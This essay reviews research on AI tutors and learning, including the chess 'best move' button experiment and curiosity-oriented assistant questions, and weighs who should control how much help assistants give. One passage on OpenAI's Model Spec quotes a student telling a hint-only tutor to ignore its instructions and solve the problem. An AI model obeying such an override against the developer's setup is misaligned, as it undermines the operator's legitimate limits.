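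OpenAI built its tutor by writing instructions for its ordinary models, and warned that this would lead to some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI*, describes asking ChatGPT for the instructions in several ways and getting the same text each time, so the text seems to be genuine. Google's *Guided Learning in Gemini* explains that its tutor instead uses LearnLM, a family of models that Google trained further for teaching. Students would have to be tested to find out whether they learn more from either tutor.

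### Trials of AI tutoring

Teachers had to decide when to help and when to hold back long before they had computers. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) calls this the "assistance dilemma". Students also influence how much help they get by choosing what to ask for. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) distinguishes instrumental help-seeking, in which learners ask for just enough to carry on by themselves, from executive help-seeking, in which they ask someone else to complete the problem or the next step. It reviews earlier research that linked executive help-seeking to poorer learning afterwards. Weaker students may ask for more of this help, so the link doesn't show that the help caused the poorer learning. The same is true of the low scores of people who asked GPT-5 to do their fraction problems.

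Trials that assign people to different kinds of help avoid the problem. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews several in which learners took a final test without AI. The results vary widely.

In a ten-session trial from 2023, 69 children aged 10 to 17 learned to program in Python, some with Codex, an OpenAI system that writes code. The Codex group did far better during training, by 1.67 standard deviations. On a test without Codex immediately afterwards, they averaged 61.3% and the others averaged 62.9%. A week later the Codex group was ahead by 0.41 standard deviations at modifying code, though with so few children the difference was only marginally reliable. As with the pupils in Turkey, practice scores were a poor guide to what the children had learned, but here the AI did no detectable harm.

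Other trials found clear gains. In a trial by Gan and colleagues, medical students who had used ChatGPT scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on an unaided orthopaedics exam. Hou and colleagues found that guided use of AI raised unaided scores by 0.86 standard deviations, while unguided use raised them by only 0.09. If scores follow a bell curve, guided use would move an average student past about 80% of the comparison group, and unguided use past about 54%. So how people use an AI system can matter much more than whether they have one.

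Guidance doesn't reliably have that much effect. The tutor that gave hints in Turkey prevented a loss but didn't produce a gain. At UMass Amherst, one class of 29 students could use AI with structured guidance and another of 28 could not. The university reports no measurable difference in exam scores or final grades, although the students with AI were more satisfied. A comparison of such small classes could easily miss a modest effect.

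Both companies have run their own trials and report gains. Google's LearnLM team randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone either to use Guided Learning in half of their weekly lessons for eight weeks or to carry on as usual. On a test without AI, pupils in the Guided Learning classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. The team registered its plan in advance and analysed results from 1,423 pupils, so this is fairly strong evidence even though Google was testing its own product.

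OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* compares college students who had access to Study Mode with others who used traditional online resources and no AI. It reports that microeconomics exam scores were roughly 15% higher in the Study Mode group. If the others had averaged 60 out of 100, the Study Mode group would have averaged about 69. Some students had trouble getting started with Study Mode, which affected how long they spent studying.

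Both companies compared their tutors with having no AI. Their results suggest that a study mode can be better than ordinary lessons or web pages, but don't show whether it is better than a plain chatbot. Comparing it with a plain chatbot would be more informative, because students who own a phone already have access to that.

An AI tutor can also help without explaining anything, by choosing problems that students still have to work through themselves. The Hechinger Report describes a five-month online Python course in which some students got problems matched to their level and others got a fixed set. The first group did better on the final exam. Angel Chung, the doctoral student who invented the tutor, equated the difference with six to nine months of schooling but called this "not a perfect estimate", and the paper was still a draft.

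*HelpCoach* (2026) describes a tool that steers learners towards targeted requests for help. One participant liked that "I do not have to stay stuck", and that getting unstuck didn't mean giving up learning. But when the researchers asked people before and after how well they managed their own learning, the ratings of those who had used HelpCoach changed no more than the ratings of those who hadn't.

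### Chess with a button

None of these trials separates the effect of the help from the effect of being able to ask for it. *Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders Long-Term Learning* (2025), by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, comes closer with an experiment on chess players. Both Bastanis had also worked on the Turkish study.

Poulidis et al. (2025) recruited 216 chess club members who had all trained for at least a year. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, reports that about half were 18 or younger and that participants could earn $10 for taking part and up to $150 in bonuses. For 12 weeks they practised at home against a chess program that adjusted to their level, alongside their usual coaching.

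When a position contained an important opportunity, every player received an alert that there was an optimal move, but the alert didn't reveal it. After the player moved, the platform either confirmed that they had found it or showed the move they had missed and explained why it mattered. A random half of the players also had a button they could press at any time to see the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation (Poulidis, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*).

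The players with the button did better in training games at first, but the others gradually caught up. When both groups played without AI after the 12 weeks, those who had trained with alerts alone had improved by 64% and those with the button by 30%. The gap remained when the researchers tested the players again weeks later, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*.

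Players with the button pressed it about five times per game in the first week and 11 times per game by the twelfth, when they were asking for a move every three or four turns. One told the researchers, "Using the option won't win me games against humans later on." Many said that pressing it made winning feel like less of an achievement. When the researchers asked what kind of training they would choose in future, 40% of these players chose to have no tips at all, more than chose any other option.

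INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* offers two explanations for the gap. One is that the button replaced useful struggle. Players learned less when they asked for help in positions that were difficult for them but within reach, while asking about very easy or hopelessly hard positions made little difference. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between the groups because players chose when to ask, but it fits the idea that people learn most from problems they can only just solve.

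The other explanation is that players with the button practised less, completing 24% fewer training games. If they had learned as much from each game as the other players did, they would have improved by about 0.76 × 64 = 49%. Playing fewer games would therefore account for about 15 of the 34 percentage points between the groups, and learning less from each game would account for the other 19.

More motivated players, measured by their weekly hours of chess before the study, lost less from having the button, but they still lost something. Stronger players lost no less than weaker ones. This counts against letting experts manage their own use of AI because they will supposedly know when they need it.

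The experiment was randomised and lasted for months, which makes it better evidence than most studies of AI and learning. But the button changed two things at once. It let players decide when to get help, and it gave them the solution before they moved, which the alerts never did. A button that produced only another alert might have done no harm. And if the platform had revealed the best move unasked every three or four turns, players might have learned just as little. So the experiment shows that solutions on demand can greatly reduce learning, but not that people should have no control over the help they get.

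Both groups also improved more than club members who hadn't used the platform, though those members weren't part of the random assignment and may have been less keen. Earlier chess computers seem to have helped too. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Much Can AI Improve Human Performance* describes a study of more than 20,000 players that used differences in access to chess computers during the Cold War. The computers became widely available in the West from 1977, but players in the Soviet Union could hardly get them until the late 1980s. Players had to find their own moves against these computers. Access to one sped up learning, especially for weaker players, because it replaced scarce human training partners.

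### Assistants that ask questions

An assistant can also leave people something to do by asking them a question. *What Makes a Question Curious* (Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues, 2026) studied how often this happens in four public collections of conversations. It separated questions that invite people to explore, such as "What else might explain this?", from those that just keep the task moving, such as "What format should I use?" Exploratory questions, which it calls curiosity-oriented, made up 17% to 28% of all the questions, depending on the collection. The conversations are from older models, so today's assistants may differ.

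Borah and colleagues paired each curiosity-oriented question with a different kind of question on the same broad topic from the same family of models. Another AI model classified whether the user's next message expressed curiosity. In three of the collections, it classified messages as curious more often after a curiosity-oriented question, by 9.5 to 13.7 percentage points. In the fourth, where people had written the assistant's side of the conversation, the difference was only 1.5 points and could easily be due to chance.

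It is tempting to conclude that the questions made people curious. But people who are already curious may prompt an assistant to ask such questions. Suppose eager users send a curious reply 40% of the time and hurried users 10% of the time, whatever the assistant asks. If eager users receive 60% of the curiosity-oriented questions and 30% of the others, then

after a curiosity-oriented question: 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%

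after another question: 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%

The questions would seem to add nine points of curiosity even if they had no effect on anybody. Borah and colleagues matched users on things like the length of their earlier messages, but nobody can match users on an interest that the conversation doesn't reveal. The researchers are careful to call their results associations.

The content of the question causes another difficulty. Someone who has just read "What assumptions are you making?" will probably write about assumptions out of politeness, and may not wonder about anything after that. The researchers followed conversations for five more user messages. People who had received a curiosity-oriented question showed slightly less curiosity than the others over the first three messages, about as much in the fourth, and 1.4 points more in the fifth. The researchers find the late rise encouraging,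 but it is small and follows three messages with the opposite result. A company could test whether such questions increase curiosity by having its assistant decide at random whether to ask one, then counting what people went on to ask.

Borah and colleagues also asked 50 people to compare three possible replies to a user's message. People mostly preferred the direct answer, though they were more willing to be asked something when the user wanted advice or help with creative work than when the user wanted an explanation. But they more often picked the curiosity-oriented question as the reply that would make them want to keep thinking. A company that trained its assistant on which reply people liked best would therefore tend to train it not to ask these questions.

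### Who should decide

One view is that adults may trade skill for convenience if they want to, as the woman who hired an accountant did. Wiblin found the machine that refuses to tie shoelaces patronising, and on this view an assistant that withholds an answer is just as patronising.

The opposing view is that people make this trade badly and may regret it. Sometimes they misjudge what they are learning. Borah and colleagues cite research in which learners favoured methods that felt more effective but taught them less. Telling such learners the facts could help, but it would have done little for the chess players, who understood the trade and still made it more often every week. Students in general may be like the chess players. FutureEd describes a RAND survey in which students worried that AI was weakening their critical thinking, while more of them admitted to using it for schoolwork.

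The economists Fudenberg and Levine (2026) show in *Taking the Easy Way Out* why someone like this might be better off without the choice. In their model, AI helps a junior researcher succeed without much skill but stops her learning from the work. Having this option can make her worse off, unlike one she could easily ignore, because resisting temptation takes effort.

As an invented example, suppose working on a problem alone is worth 10 to a learner, getting the answer from AI is worth 6, and resisting the AI takes away 3. Without AI she gets 10. If AI is available and she resists it, she gets 10 − 3 = 7, so its availability leaves her 3 worse off even though she never used it. If resisting took away 5, she would get 5 by resisting, so she would use the AI and get 6. Fudenberg and Levine also found that AI can increase the skill people acquire, so the model isn't a general case for banning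 it.

Glessmer suspects that the chess players who chose "no tips" wanted to escape the temptation. Most of the players with the button chose something else, and someone who plays chess to relax may be quite happy to improve by 30%. Defenders of free choice can fairly say that one rule for everyone would have suited the 40% who chose "no tips" at the expense of the rest.

Adults have the right to trade away a skill, but that right doesn't extend to a child who pastes the problem about the school buses into a chatbot. Her school assigned the problem only so that she would learn from it. Parents and teachers already decide when children may use a calculator, so they can reasonably insist that a chatbot give her hints instead of answers. They can't enforce that rule with a study mode that she can switch off. But if someone else always decides when she gets help, she won't learn to decide for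 herself, so adults should loosen the rule as she gets older.

A trainee doctor is an adult, and she may care more about finishing her shift than about reading X-rays unaided. But her future patients need someone who can tell when the AI is wrong, so the hospital can require her to commit to a diagnosis on practice cases before she sees the AI's. When a real patient is in danger, she should get the best available answer at once and go over the reasoning afterwards. The main reason to limit help here is the risk to other people, so the limit would be justified even if she never regretted relying on the AI.

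A man who wants a letter cancelling his gym membership would gain almost nothing by writing it himself. The assistant should write it, and asking him first what he thinks a cancellation letter should achieve would be absurd. Having hundreds of such letters written for him might leave him less able to write a difficult one, such as a letter of condolence. But he would suffer most from that, he can still practise later, and he may have decided long ago that he doesn't care. If he is learning English and has said he wants to improve, the assistant should respond differently, perhaps by offering to correct a draft he writes himself.

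The objection to paternalism is therefore strong in the case of the letter and weak in the case of the homework. It can be weak even when the user is an adult, because other people may depend on the user's skill, as patients depend on the doctor's.

### What the companies' guidelines ask for

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, falls between the two views. It allows people to rely on Claude for some tasks if, on reflection, they would endorse doing so. Someone who asks for code, for example, may or may not want to learn programming. Under the constitution, Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives.

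This test gives sensible results for the man with the letter. It is harder to apply to the chess players, who did not endorse relying on help when the researchers asked them. A single press of the button looks the same whether or not the player will regret it, so an assistant would need to know what the player had said before or notice that the requests had doubled.

OpenAI's guidelines, the Model Spec, deal more directly with emotional dependence than with loss of skills. A revision in October 2025 added that the assistant should not encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself, but a person can forget how to do algebra without either. The first edition, from May 2024, has an example more relevant to who controls the help. A developer has told the model to act as a maths tutor and give hints instead of answers, and a student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem.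 The model is supposed to keep giving hints. Under this rule, a school that builds its own tutor can limit pupils to hints, but a pupil using Study Mode in ordinary ChatGPT can turn it off.

### Between refusing and obeying

An assistant could give hints by default on accounts that schools provide and direct answers by default everywhere else. This respects the choices of people who change the setting, but it does less for people like the chess players, who had to press a button for every answer and pressed it anyway.

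A short delay might work better than a setting. Knowledge at Wharton suggests making students wait 30 seconds for a hint, or allowing only a certain number of requests per session. With a limit of three revealed moves per game, the chess players could still have chosen where they most wanted help. The experiment didn't test either idea. People might just look at something else for 30 seconds, or open another chatbot that answers immediately.

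People could also set limits for themselves. The woman learning to program could tell her assistant on Monday to give her only hints for the rest of the month, and to wait a day before changing that rule if she asks. Much of the objection to paternalism wouldn't apply, because she would have set the limit herself. In Fudenberg and Levine's model, it would also make resisting somewhat easier on Friday, since she couldn't have the answer that evening. But her deadline may be real, so she might want to allow herself one exception a month.

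The simplest approach is to ask people whether they want the answer or the skill. Timing matters, because someone stuck an hour before a deadline will say "the answer" every time, and someone who only wants a letter written will soon find the question annoying. An assistant could ask once for each subject, when the person first uses it for that subject, and ask again if their requests change a great deal. It could then show a chess player, for example, that their requests had risen from five to 11 per game, and let them decide whether to carry on.

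Learners and systems can also share control over each request. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) describes a physics course in which one group of students chose both the topic and the kind of help they got. Another group could only name the topic or problem they were struggling with, and the system chose the kind of help. For example, it gave hints to a student who had trouble with one problem about Newton's second law, but explained the underlying ideas and set more practice if the student had trouble with several.

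Adding groups to the chess experiment would show which of these arrangements works. One group could have a button that gives only a hint, another could have the original button with a limit set by the researchers, and players in a third could choose their own limits at the start of each week. If the third group learned as much as the players who had only alerts, people could keep control of their help by setting limits in advance. If they set generous limits and raised them every week, their self-control would have failed even when they were planning ahead. That would strengthen the case for letting the system decide, at least for people who say they want to learn.
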